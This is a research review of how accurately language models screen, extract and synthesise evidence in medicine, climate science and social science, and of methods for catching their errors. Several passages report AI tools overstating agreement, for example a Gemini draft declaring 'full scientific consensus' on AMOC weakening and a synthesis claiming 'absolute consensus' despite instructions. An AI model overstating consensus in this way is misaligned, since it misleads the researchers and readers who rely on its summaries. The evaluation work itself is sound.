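It is unclear how many eligible studies otto-SR missed. The median number of wrong exclusions per review was 0, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. Exclusions are whole numbers, so the 0.25 must come from interpolation. By the usual formula, it means that three of the 12 reviews lost at least one study. The original reviews had only about five studies each, so one missing study could matter a great deal. However, the project's website counts all 64 original studies as correctly identified. It also lists 54 additional studies, which would make the total 118 instead of 114.

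The team also updated the reviews, so some of the 50 or so extra studies may have been published after the original searches rather than missed by the original authors.

The old and new reviews can also differ in significance without contradicting each other. In the example above, adding trial A to trial B makes a non-significant result significant, but the risk ratio moves only from 0.85 to 0.82. For the three changed reviews, a doctor would want to know how far the estimates moved and whether the new intervals still include effects too small to matter.

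Outside researchers would normally test such results by running the system themselves, but it had not been released to the public as of 2026, according to the University of British Columbia wiki page *Otto-SR*.

Most criticism has been of the field as a whole. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues conclude in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* that studies rarely include safeguards that others can verify. Their co-authors include Cao and David Moher, who both worked on otto-SR. Cochrane made a similar complaint when it launched its own study of AI tools, saying that many existing evaluations have methodological limitations, according to Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane launches adaptive platform study to evaluate AI tools for evidence synthesis*.

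### Cochrane's own test

*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* is the protocol for that study. CESAR borrows its design from COVID-19 drug trials that tested several treatments against one shared control group and dropped those that failed. Here the treatments are AI tools, and the control is the ordinary human process. New tools can be added without restarting the study, which matters because models change faster than researchers can publish.

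Gartlehner, who also led the extraction study above, described the plan in a talk. The researchers plan to randomly assign tools to 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. They will compare people working alone, people working with a tool, and a tool working alone at screening abstracts, screening full texts and extracting data. They will also repeat the fully automated tasks ten times in a day to see whether the results change, and check whether errors alter the meta-analysis or the certainty of the evidence.

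Cochrane chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge as the first two tools from 48 submissions. otto-SR made the shortlist of nine but not the first round, so CESAR will not independently check its results unless otto-SR joins later. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his two institutions, has owned a stake in Nested Knowledge since 2024, and that he has no personal financial relationship with either company.

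To stay in the study, a tool must have an estimated sensitivity of at least 80% for screening and 90% for extraction. The upper end of its confidence interval must also reach 95% for screening and 98% for extraction. These limits come mainly from a survey of what users expect of AI.

Human reviewers might not pass this test. In Gartlehner and colleagues' extraction study, the human-only method had a sensitivity of 86.5%, with an upper limit of 87.3%, so it would fail both extraction limits. Claude with a human checker, at 89.4%, would also fail both. In otto-SR's screening test, the human reviewers were less than two points above the 80% minimum. Users seem to expect more of a tool than reviewers achieve without one, so a tool that fails the limits could still be better than the process it would replace. This is why CESAR's shared human control group is useful.

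The study is probably too small to detect modest differences, because review updates often add few studies and the researchers will divide the reviews between tools. If one tool's reviews contained 37 eligible studies and it found 35 of them, its sensitivity would be 95%, but the confidence interval would run from 82% to 99%.

Cochrane (2026) announced in September that it had published the protocol for CESAR and expected findings later in the year.

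### Where models match people

Models are closest to human accuracy in screening and data extraction. A system built for screening, with tested prompts and a decision on every record, can probably match two human screeners and may miss fewer studies. For extraction, the best evidence favours having a person check the model's work, which is faster than extraction without a model and about as accurate. otto-SR's results suggest that a model might do well without the check, but the comparison group was weak, and swapping one pair of numbers can reverse a trial's result.

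The case is much weaker for the other stages. No test here shows that a model can replace a reviewer's search, and even the best systems in MetaSyn omitted nearly half of the studies that belonged in a review. For risk of bias, otto-SR's assessments agree well with adjudicated ones, but nobody has compared it with people on the same studies. Models are furthest from replacing reviewers in drawing the final conclusion, because they often reach a different answer than the reviewers did even when given the right studies.

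## Do the medical results carry over to climate science and other fields?

Models make some of the same errors in climate science as in medicine. They recognise support more easily than contradiction, and they overstate how far studies agree. How often they make these errors is much less certain in climate science. Researchers have tested models on climate claims, confidence ratings and literature reviews, but nobody seems to have built a climate equivalent of MedEvidence or measured how many conflicts between climate studies a system finds.

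### Projections instead of trials

Climate scientists cannot run randomized trials on the whole planet, so they combine observations, physical theory and computer models. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) call many of the resulting questions "verification-poor" because no repeatable experiment can settle them. Under GRADE, most of this evidence would normally start at low certainty, even when scientists understand the physics well.

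A climate projection is also conditional on a scenario, which is an assumed path of future emissions, and it measures change from a baseline period. Suppose two studies use the same scenario, but one projects 2.7°C of warming by the end of the century and the other projects 1.85°C. They agree if the first measures from 1850–1900 and the second from 1995–2014, because the world warmed by about 0.85°C between those periods. A third study could project 4.4°C without contradicting either if it assumed much higher emissions.

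The opposite mistake, missing a real disagreement, is harder to spot. If two studies both project 2.7°C of warming under the same scenario but measure it from those two baselines, their projections differ by 0.85°C.

DrugCon can group medical claims by drug and disease. Climate findings have no equally standard format, so a detector would have to extract the scenario, baseline, period and region from prose. An abstract may not state them all.

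The statistics for combining results also differ. When medical trials agree, pooling them narrows the interval. *Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) examines a procedure for combining climate models' estimates of how far climate change has altered extreme weather. In a test with invented data, every model gave an estimate of 5 with an interval from 4 to 15, yet adding more models did not narrow the combined interval. The paper treats this as a flaw because it makes the common assumption that the models are roughly independent. If models share code, and therefore errors, the wide interval is partly justified.

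### The IPCC's confidence scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes uncertainty on two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the quantity and quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Likelihood is a probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. A summary that changed "low confidence" to "unlikely" would be wrong, because low confidence means the evidence is weak or disputed, not that the finding is probably false.

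For *ClimateX* (2023), Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth collected 8,094 sentences from recent IPCC reports, each with a confidence level in brackets. They removed the level and asked models to guess it. Given four examples, GPT-4 was right for 47% of 300 test sentences. The same researchers tested newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025).

| Method | Correct |
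|---|---|
| Three college-educated people without climate expertise | 36.2% |
| A word-spotting program written by OpenAI's o3 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| A small model trained on other IPCC sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

Lacombe and colleagues attribute the last result to the evidence the search found. But they don't describe any attempt to exclude the IPCC's own reports, which are online, so the model may often have found the original sentence with its confidence level attached. The 89.3% is therefore weak evidence that a model can grade climate research.

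Even the scores without search partly measure how well a model reads wording. The o3 program guessed "high" for sentences containing "very likely" and "low" for those containing "unlikely". This confuses the two vocabularies, but the program still did better than the three people.

Most models overestimated the IPCC's confidence, especially for sentences it had rated low or medium. But "low" was the bottom of the test's scale, so any wrong guess about a low-rated sentence had to be too high. Across all the sentences, Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses were too high by an average of only 0.07 of a level.

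The researchers also conclude that longer reasoning makes models worse at this task. In their one detailed test, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 41.7% right without reasoning, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with more, and 41.7% again with the maximum. This is a reason not to expect longer reasoning to help, but it is weak evidence that longer reasoning consistently lowers accuracy.

A better test would let the model read the evidence before rating a claim. The US National Climate Assessment makes this possible because it gives each claim a confidence level and a summary of the evidence. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses the assessment to build such a dataset.

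### Checking claims against papers

CLIMATE-FEVER, a dataset from 2020, pairs climate claims with passages from Wikipedia. ClimateCheck, a competition that began in 2025, uses scientific abstracts instead. According to *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025), the first round had 435 claims written like social-media posts and 394,269 publications to search.

*ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) expanded the dataset to 958 claims and 4,927 claim-abstract pairs. Annotators labelled each abstract as supporting the claim, refuting it or giving too little information to decide. The best 2026 system used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and had an F1 of 0.740, barely above the previous winner's 0.725 on the same test set.

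This F1 gives more weight to common labels, and only 14% of the test pairs were refutations. Refutations were also the hardest to recognise, and the systems correctly labelled between 5% and 68% of them. One system, running on GPT-4o-mini, labelled 39% of the refuting abstracts as support. The three systems that Abu Ahmad and colleagues examined most closely also labelled between 27% and 48% of the abstracts with too little information as support. A reader relying on these labels would see more agreement with a claim than the literature contains.

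The systems did worst on claims that climate policies won't work or that climate science is unreliable, which are hard to refute with any abstract. The policy claims often depend on values or economics, and someone who distrusts climate science has no reason to accept a scientific paper as disproof.

ClimateCheck measures how well systems check public claims, many of which are false. When two climate studies disagree, both are usually serious attempts to answer a question, and the system has to compare their methods. A good score on ClimateCheck would not show that a system can make that comparison.

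#### The same checkers in three sciences

The most direct comparison between fields does not include climate science. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, tested several claim checkers on 718 claims from expert databases, such as that an object is a planet or that one protein activates another. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows results for Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that could search for papers.

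| Subject of the claims | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions between proteins | 83% | 13% | 4% |
| Gene regulation | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Molecules that bind to receptors | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| Planets outside the solar system | 55% | 12% | 33% |
| States of atomic nuclei | 22% | 13% | 65% |

Claude Code was right far less often in nuclear physics than in biology, but it was wrong no more often. It mostly abstained, which does much less harm than giving a wrong verdict.

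Another checker, FIRE, abstained on only 12% of the 85 nuclear claims but was right on just 8%, so it gave wrong verdicts on 68. Only eight of the claims were false, so FIRE must have marked at least 60 true claims as refuted. It had been right on 75% of the protein claims. A system that works well in biology can therefore report many contradictions that don't exist in another field. FIRE probably did this because it treats a failure to find support as evidence against the claim.

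Differences in search tools and claim filtering, as well as subject, could explain part of the gap between fields. The agents could search PubMed for the biology claims but had only Semantic Scholar for the others. Ai and colleagues also removed claims that a model could answer from memory, but they did this only for the astronomy, nuclear and gene-regulation sets, and not for the other two biology sets. Claude Code still got 82% of the gene-regulation claims right, so memory can't explain the whole gap.

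### A draft that announced a consensus

In late 2025, a group of 13 climate scientists used a Gemini-based assistant from Google DeepMind to assess the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries heat across the Atlantic. They chose this topic partly because observations, climate models and indirect records of past climate give conflicting evidence.

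Gemini 3 Pro's draft claimed "full scientific consensus" that the circulation was weakening and gave medium confidence that human activity was the cause. The scientists rejected the claim of consensus and reduced the confidence to low. They also added missing evidence, including measurements of heat exchange between air and sea that suggest the circulation has been more stable than researchers thought. Buck and colleagues conclude that the assistant seemed to smooth over conflicts to produce a unified account.

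In the study, 93.9% of the draft's sentences survived into the final report. A sentence counted as surviving if the final report covered the same theme, even if the scientists had changed its conclusion, so the figure does not measure accuracy. The scientists also contributed 58.3% of the final report's sentences on themes the draft had not covered.

The group spent about 46 hours on the work and estimated that it would normally take 100 to 200. No comparison group did the work without the assistant, and the scientists co-authored the study, so the time saved is uncertain. The corrections are better evidence, because anyone can compare the published draft with the final text.

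### A test against 102 articles

Newer models overstated agreement too. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tools in July and August 2026 with an earlier review of articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. That review, by the meteorologist David Schultz and two colleagues, covered the 102 articles that used the term, of which 18 discussed it in depth and the rest mentioned it in passing.

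Five tools searched for articles containing the phrase. Two repeated the search after one of the researchers logged in to a university library.

| Tool | Model | Articles found | With library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
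| Claude web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | not tested |

Much of the difficulty therefore came from limited access to the articles' text. Many of the articles mention the phrase only in their main text, which a search of titles and abstracts can't reach. Some websites also blocked the tools from articles that people could read for free. Medical reviewers would face a similar problem if they needed a detail that abstracts omit, but abstracts are usually enough to find a trial of a particular drug.

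Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM (a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents) then received all 102 articles. They recognised the 18 substantial ones, but Codex also classified 79% of the passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. A tool that makes this mistake could count a remark repeated in many introductions as independent support for a claim.

#### What the two experts found

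Each of the three tools also wrote a synthesis on ten themes, including the meaning of the term, the origin of the air, and the points on which articles agreed and disagreed. Four of the themes reflected problems that the human review had already identified. Because the tools were given these themes, the test can't show whether they would have found the problems on their own.

The prompt instructed the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it, but one synthesis claimed "absolute consensus". Schultz, who scored the syntheses without knowing which tool had written them, noted that all three used unusually strong language about areas of agreement.

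This literature contains a real inconsistency about the plume. The original definition, from 1968, describes it as warm, dry air above a moist layer, but several later articles describe it as moist. One synthesis repeated the later description, but Claude Code listed the inconsistency among the gaps in the research, so at least one tool could detect it when it had all the articles.

Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the syntheses were mostly accurate but that both experts found little insight in them. Alexandra Anderson-Frey's scores fit this conclusion better than Schultz's. Anderson-Frey, a storm researcher who had not worked on the original review, gave the tools between 3.6 and 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy and between 2.3 and 2.5 for insight. Schultz gave Claude Code 4.3 for accuracy and 4.2 for insight. The two experts gave the same score only 24% of the time.

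The prompt may also have discouraged insight, since it included a penalty for unsupported statements and no request for interpretation. Each tool ran once on one topic, so the ranking could easily change in another test.

### Auditing climate-policy studies

Governments rarely introduce climate policies at random, so economists often use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose emissions fall by 10% in provinces with a carbon price and by 4% in provinces without one. Economists using this method would attribute the difference of six percentage points to the price, which is correct only if emissions would have followed the same trend in both groups without it. Two evaluations of the same policy can conflict because one relies on a false assumption of this kind.

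*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, a system that checks whether a study supports 11 such requirements. This is roughly what otto-SR does when it assesses bias in medical studies. To test ARGUS, the researchers wrote a short, sound policy study and made 11 copies, each with one planted flaw.

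A keyword program detected two of the 11 flaws (18%), and ARGUS, running on GPT-4o, detected eight (73%). Neither raised a false alarm on the sound version. With only 11 flaws, the 95% confidence interval for ARGUS's detection rate is wide, from 43% to 90%.

The improvement came from the language model rather than the elaborate design around it. A single GPT-4o prompt containing the whole study detected nine of the 11 flaws, and a separate prompt for each requirement detected all of them. ARGUS missed three flaws that the researchers had created by deleting a section, because it abstained when its search for the relevant passage found nothing.

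False alarms depended heavily on the model. In a larger test with 33 flaws, ARGUS had a false-alarm rate of 9% with GPT-4o. With Claude Opus 4.8, it detected the flaw in all 22 comparisons where the researchers had introduced one by rewriting text, but it also found fault with the sound version in 18 of them.

Results on real papers were much worse. The researchers ran ARGUS on 26 economics papers, none of which was a climate-policy evaluation in the narrow sense, and it abstained on about 40% of its assessments. Two annotators also assessed five of the papers. ARGUS completed 33 assessments on those five, of which eight matched the annotators' and 25 were too severe. Answering "medium risk" every time would have matched the annotators on 26 of the 33.

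ARGUS's ratings were too severe mostly when it retrieved a weakly relevant passage and concluded that the paper lacked the necessary evidence. A reviewer who used these ratings to explain a conflict between studies could conclude that almost any study, including the correct one, was seriously flawed.

### Studies of AI and work

Social scientists face a similar mix of projections and measurements. According to a 2024 projection by the McKinsey Global Institute, as much as 30% of the hours people work could be automated by 2030 with the help of generative AI. A 2025 study of about 25,000 Danish workers found no statistically significant change in hours or wages within a year of adopting chatbots. Shafqat, Patterson and Liss (2026), in *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework*, point out that these findings don't contradict each other, because the Danish study covers a shorter period, 11 occupations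 and one class of tools. The projection is also about what AI could do, not what employers had done with it.

The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM on 244 documents about AI and work, including research papers, industry reports, policy briefs and news articles. Claude had the highest screening accuracy, 82.8%, but a program that accepted every document would have scored about 75%, because experts kept at least 183 of them. Gemini and NotebookLM scored 74%.

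Two experts, one a member of the research team, rated the models' analyses of single documents. Summaries of methods and main findings averaged around 4 out of 5, while accounts of future directions averaged between 2.9 and 3.5. The models also described studies' limitations less well, and readers need to know those limitations to explain why two results differ.

Shafqat and colleagues report that performance fell most in interpretation and in synthesis across sources, although they describe the syntheses without scoring them. All four models acknowledged contradictions between sources, but the researchers had designed the prompts to preserve them. They did not count how many conflicts each model missed, invented or explained correctly.

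## How are synthesis errors caught?

A summary can report every study correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Conflict-aware abstention withholds the riskiest answers. Researchers also try to catch such errors by checking citations, comparing numbers across similar studies, asking a second model, or having a person read the output. All of these checks miss some errors. Many of the published tests use invented papers or general-knowledge questions, so it is hard to know how well the checks would work in a real review.

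### Checking citations claim by claim

A citation checker splits a summary into claims and tests whether the cited source supports each one. It can catch invented references, misquoted numbers and claims that go beyond their source, but it can also accept sources that don't support the claim. In the ClimateCheck competition, some abstracts had too little information to judge a claim, and three systems labelled between 27% and 48% of these as supporting it. A citation checker that made this error as often would pass many bad citations.

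Even a perfect citation checker would miss an omission. Suppose five trials have tested a drug. Patients who took it had fewer heart attacks in trials 1, 2 and 3 but more in trials 4 and 5, and in trial 4 the extra heart attacks began in the first year. A model writes three sentences:

- The drug prevents heart attacks (trial 1).
- The benefit appears within a year (trial 2).
- The most common side effect is headache (trial 3).

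Each cited trial supports its sentence, so the summary gets a perfect score, but a reader would never learn that two trials found harm.

### Checking each claim against every source

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, describe a method that would catch this omission. A language model compares each claim with every document, not just the cited one, and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Two scores summarise the labels, and lower is better for both:

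- ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims that have at least one document on each side.
- ConflictScore-Ratio is calculated for each claim by dividing the number of contradicting documents by the number that either support or contradict it. The score is the average over all claims.

For the summary above, the labels would be:

| Claim | Supporting trials | Contradicting trials | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
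| The drug prevents heart attacks | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| The benefit appears within a year | 2 | 4 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| The most common side effect is headache | 3 | none | 0 |

Two of the three claims have trials on both sides, so the Count is 0.67. The Ratio is (0.40 + 0.50 + 0) / 3 = 0.30.

To improve the scores, the model could write that three trials found fewer heart attacks and two found more. All five trials would then support the sentence, because Liu and colleagues count a document as support even if it backs only part of a claim. But the software might split the sentence into one claim about the three trials and another about the two. Some trials could then support each claim while others contradict it, and the summary reporting both results would score as badly as the one-sided summary.

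#### How well it works

Liu and colleagues tested the labelling step on ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 claims with documents, where 56% of the claims had conflicting evidence. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method had 98.0% precision and 90.1% recall.

Just over half of the claims came from datasets whose makers had created conflicts by altering documents or adding false ones. Another part of ConflictBench is closer to a scientific dispute, as it uses web pages that disagree about contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. The method wrongly reported a conflict for 13 of the 79 claims in that part that had none. If only 5% of the claims in a literature had conflicting evidence, about 23% of the conflicts the method reported would be real at that part's error rates, and about 68% at the overall rates. The method's true performance may be better, because Liu and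 colleagues attributed 28 of the 50 errors they examined to wrong labels in the original datasets.

They also used the scores to grade short reports that models wrote from conflicting web pages, with 100 reports per set-up. About half the claims in the reports had evidence on both sides, and asking for balance hardly helped. A request to hedge lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's Count from 0.513 to 0.504. Detailed rules for handling conflicts raised Qwen3-32B's Count from 0.539 to 0.558. The splitting problem could explain part of this, since a model that attributes each view to its source produces more one-sided claims.

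Telling a model about specific conflicts worked better. Liu and colleagues had models answer questions about common misconceptions using ten web documents, then gave them the conflict labels and asked again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% with the labels, but only to 86.8% when the researchers just asked it to take account of the evidence. On questions where the method had found a conflict, the labels led the model to correct 37 of its 50 wrong answers and change five of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 mini gained only one percentage point, correcting 16 answers and changing eight from right to wrong.

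In one case, a model correctly stated that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then switched to a wrong answer because several documents repeated the popular belief that chewing gum is illegal. ConflictScore gives every document the same weight, so it has the same flaw as counting positive and negative studies. If trials 4 and 5 above were large and well run and the other three were small, the first claim's ratio would still be 0.40.

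The method also checks only the documents it is given. If the search had missed trials 4 and 5, both scores would be zero. Checking more documents takes more computation, because a summary with 30 claims and 50 studies needs 1,500 comparisons. Liu and colleagues note that a model can work faster if it reads all the documents at once, but that it then often overlooks contradictions.

### Comparing a number with similar studies

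Comparing a trial with similar ones might reveal a mistake such as swapped treatment groups. In trial A, one of the heart-drug trials from the first section, this mistake changed the risk ratio from 0.80 to 1.25.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-based Scientific Literature Analysis Using Peer Context Outlier Detection* (Xie, Jacobson and colleagues, 2026) automates this comparison. A language model extracts a number from each paper, and an embedding model finds papers on similar subjects with similar methods. The software then calculates how far each number is from those in similar papers, as a fraction of the full range. For example, if the risk ratios in a collection run from 0.70 to 1.30, values of 0.80 and 1.25 differ by 0.45/0.60, or 0.75 of the range. The software flags a paper for human review if its "surprising score" exceeds a threshold.

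The published formula for that score can rank a paper that agrees with its neighbours above one that differs from them. For each neighbour, it adds the similarity of the two papers to the difference between their numbers, with a weight on each, and then sums over all neighbours. If both weights are 1, a paper that agrees perfectly with 20 neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.9, scores 20 × 0.9 = 18. A paper that differs as much as possible from five equally similar neighbours scores 5 × (0.9 + 1) = 9.5. A reviewer would therefore check the ordinary paper first. Multiplying similarity by difference would avoid this. The problem would have been hard to notice in the published tests, which used groups of equal size.

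Those tests also used synthetic papers with planted errors. Among 168 papers from six sciences, the method flagged 53, including all 42 with planted errors, for a precision of 79%. Among 200 computer-science papers, it found 49 of the 50 planted errors. This is a recall of 98%, though Xie and colleagues call it precision. They do not report how many sound papers the method also flagged, which is needed to calculate precision.

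The planted errors were easy to find because they were three to five times outside the normal range. A rule that rejected any value outside that range should have caught them all. Swapping two treatment groups usually gives a plausible number, which is much harder to recognise as a mistake.

A true but unusual result can look like an error. If trial B really had found a risk ratio of 1.30, the method could flag it just as it would flag the swapped trial A. Xie and colleagues accept that their score can't separate mistakes from valid differences, and recommend it only for deciding what people should check first. Used this way, it could also help find contradictions, because a reviewer who opened the flagged paper would find either an extraction error or a real conflict. But software that automatically discarded flagged values would remove the studies that disagree with the rest.

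The opposite mistake is harder to catch. If a model swapped the groups in a trial with a true risk ratio of 1.30, the result would become 0.77. That would fit with ratios of 0.80 and 0.85, so the check would miss a real contradiction.

### Asking again, or asking another model

Running the same model again can reveal random slips, such as a number it reads correctly in one run but not in the next, but it can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. A second model can reveal that kind of mistake only if it doesn't make the same one.

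Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same five false claims in 1,000. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the text answers of 15 open models. With that correlation, both would accept about 21 in 1,000. The second model alone accepts 50, and the first would catch about 29 of those, compared with 45 if their errors were independent.

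In the tests, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims on average. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. That figure would be lower in a literature with fewer false claims, because the tests paired each true claim with a false opposite.

Choosing models from different families did little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured this with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second model may therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family.

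More accurate models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company.

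Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will often agree on the true answer and both be marked wrong. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so people's errors would probably overlap by more than 33% too. But shared errors also affect tests graded by a model. Kim and colleagues found that these graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

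These tests used general factual questions, but there is some evidence that models also make the same errors in evidence synthesis. In MedEvidence, all 25 models were wrong on 53 of the 284 questions (19%), so a vote among them would have been wrong on at least those. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek also missed the same six of nine contradictions in medical answers. Researchers have nevertheless tried using agreement between models as a safeguard. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (2026), for example, tests it as a way to choose studies for a review.

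#### Asking about the opposite claim

One way to find shared errors without knowing the right answers is to ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more than 72. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one. If two models answer yes to both, they share an error.

The check misses consistent errors. If a model wrongly answers yes to "more" and no to "less", its answers don't contradict each other. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers. A reviewer could use the check by asking a model whether a trial found fewer heart attacks and, in a separate session, whether it found more.

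### Human checkers

A person who checks a model's output against the original paper can catch mistakes that several models share. But people may trust the output too much. Macnamara (2026), in a commentary on AI data extraction, warns of automation bias, in which people favour an automated system's information over a human expert's, even when the system is less accurate.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists showed a strong effect of this kind. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

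The effect may be smaller in evidence synthesis than in mammography, because reviewers can look up a number in the paper. It may be larger for judgements such as risk of bias. Experts also agreed with ContraCrow more often when they read its reasoning, although the tests with and without the reasoning used different claims and different measures of agreement.

#### How many errors do reviewers catch?

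The best study of human checking in real reviews, by Gartlehner and colleagues, found that 9.0% of the items Claude extracted still had errors after a person checked them. The share of errors that the checkers caught depends on how many Claude had made. They caught about two-thirds if Claude had made errors in 27% of items, but only a quarter if it had made errors in 12%.

The higher figure is realistic for some tools. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, AI extracted an average of 72.9% of items accurately. About 13% were incorrect, 5% were incomplete and 8% were missing. It made at least one error or omission in every study and got a quarter of the cost results wrong.

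Missing results are probably the hardest errors for a checker to notice. The checker can compare a wrong number with the paper, but has to read the paper to find results the model did not extract.

Models and people may also struggle with the same items. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* tested an AI platform called ISLaR on a review of the cost-effectiveness of pneumococcal vaccination. For 61.0% of ISLaR's extraction errors, human reviewers had also disagreed with one another. A single checker might miss many such errors, but two people working independently could notice that their answers differed. Whether ISLaR's errors were concentrated on difficult items also depends on how often the reviewers disagreed when ISLaR was right.

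Researchers could measure detection more directly by planting known errors. They could change some correct values, omit others and swap a few treatment groups, then count how many of the changes reviewers found. The errors would need to be about as rare as in real use, since people may check more carefully if they keep finding mistakes.

#### What checking costs in time

Reviewers usually save time by checking a model's work instead of extracting everything themselves, as in Gartlehner and colleagues' study. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes a smaller experiment in which two medical researchers took 83 seconds per item with a model's help and 114 seconds without it. Their accuracy was 85% with help and 80% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

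Help with screening can save more time. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* reports that two people picked the ten most relevant papers from a list of 100 in 44.2% less time, and found more of the relevant ones, when a system called TrialMind had ranked the list first. With only two participants, this is weak evidence of how much time a typical reviewer would save.

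All these studies measure the time people spent checking. A reviewer who accepts the model's answers without opening the paper will appear very efficient, so a large time saving is an improvement only if the error rate does not rise.

### Rules for authors and tool makers

Four organisations that publish systematic reviews have agreed on common rules for using AI: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of their joint AI Methods Group. Review authors may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of their review, and they remain responsible for the result.

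Authors must disclose any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement. This includes selecting studies, extracting data, assessing bias, combining results, grading certainty and drafting text about the strength of the evidence. They generally needn't disclose help with spelling or grammar. They should report:

- the tool's name, its version and when they used it;
- what they used it for, and which parts of the review it affected;
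- evidence that it is sound and suits this particular review;
- any financial or other interest they have in it;
- its limitations and how these might affect the review.

Researchers should describe how they checked the model's output and, where practical, publish their prompts, data and code. Someone who doubted a conclusion could then trace it to the step that produced it.

#### Verification and validation

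The position statement draws on RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), a set of three guidance papers. The third paper, which Cochrane describes as new guidance from March 2026, sorts AI uses into five categories: acceptable, acceptable after human verification, acceptable after validation within the review, exploratory only, and not acceptable. For example, search agents such as Elicit are acceptable for exploring a subject but not for a review's formal search.

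*What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) reports that the current recommendation for tools built on large language models is "proceed with mitigations". Review authors must either verify the output or validate the tool in their own review. *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* (Thomas and Hair) gives drafting text and translating search queries as examples of work that needs verification. Screening, data extraction and quality assessment need validation.

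Verification usually means that a person reads and corrects the entire output. To validate a tool, authors measure its performance on part of their own review and decide whether it is good enough for the rest. Validation saves more work than verification but doesn't reveal which of the remaining items are wrong. If authors check 100 randomly chosen items and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or about 60 errors in a review with 2,000 extracted items.

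#### What tool makers should publish

Flemyng and colleagues call on developers to explain publicly how their tools work, publish full evaluations and disclose strengths, limitations and possible biases. Under the RAISE guidance, developers should also keep monitoring a tool after release. Thomas and Hair add that developers should not test a prompt on the same data they used to write it, and should check whether a model gives stable answers.

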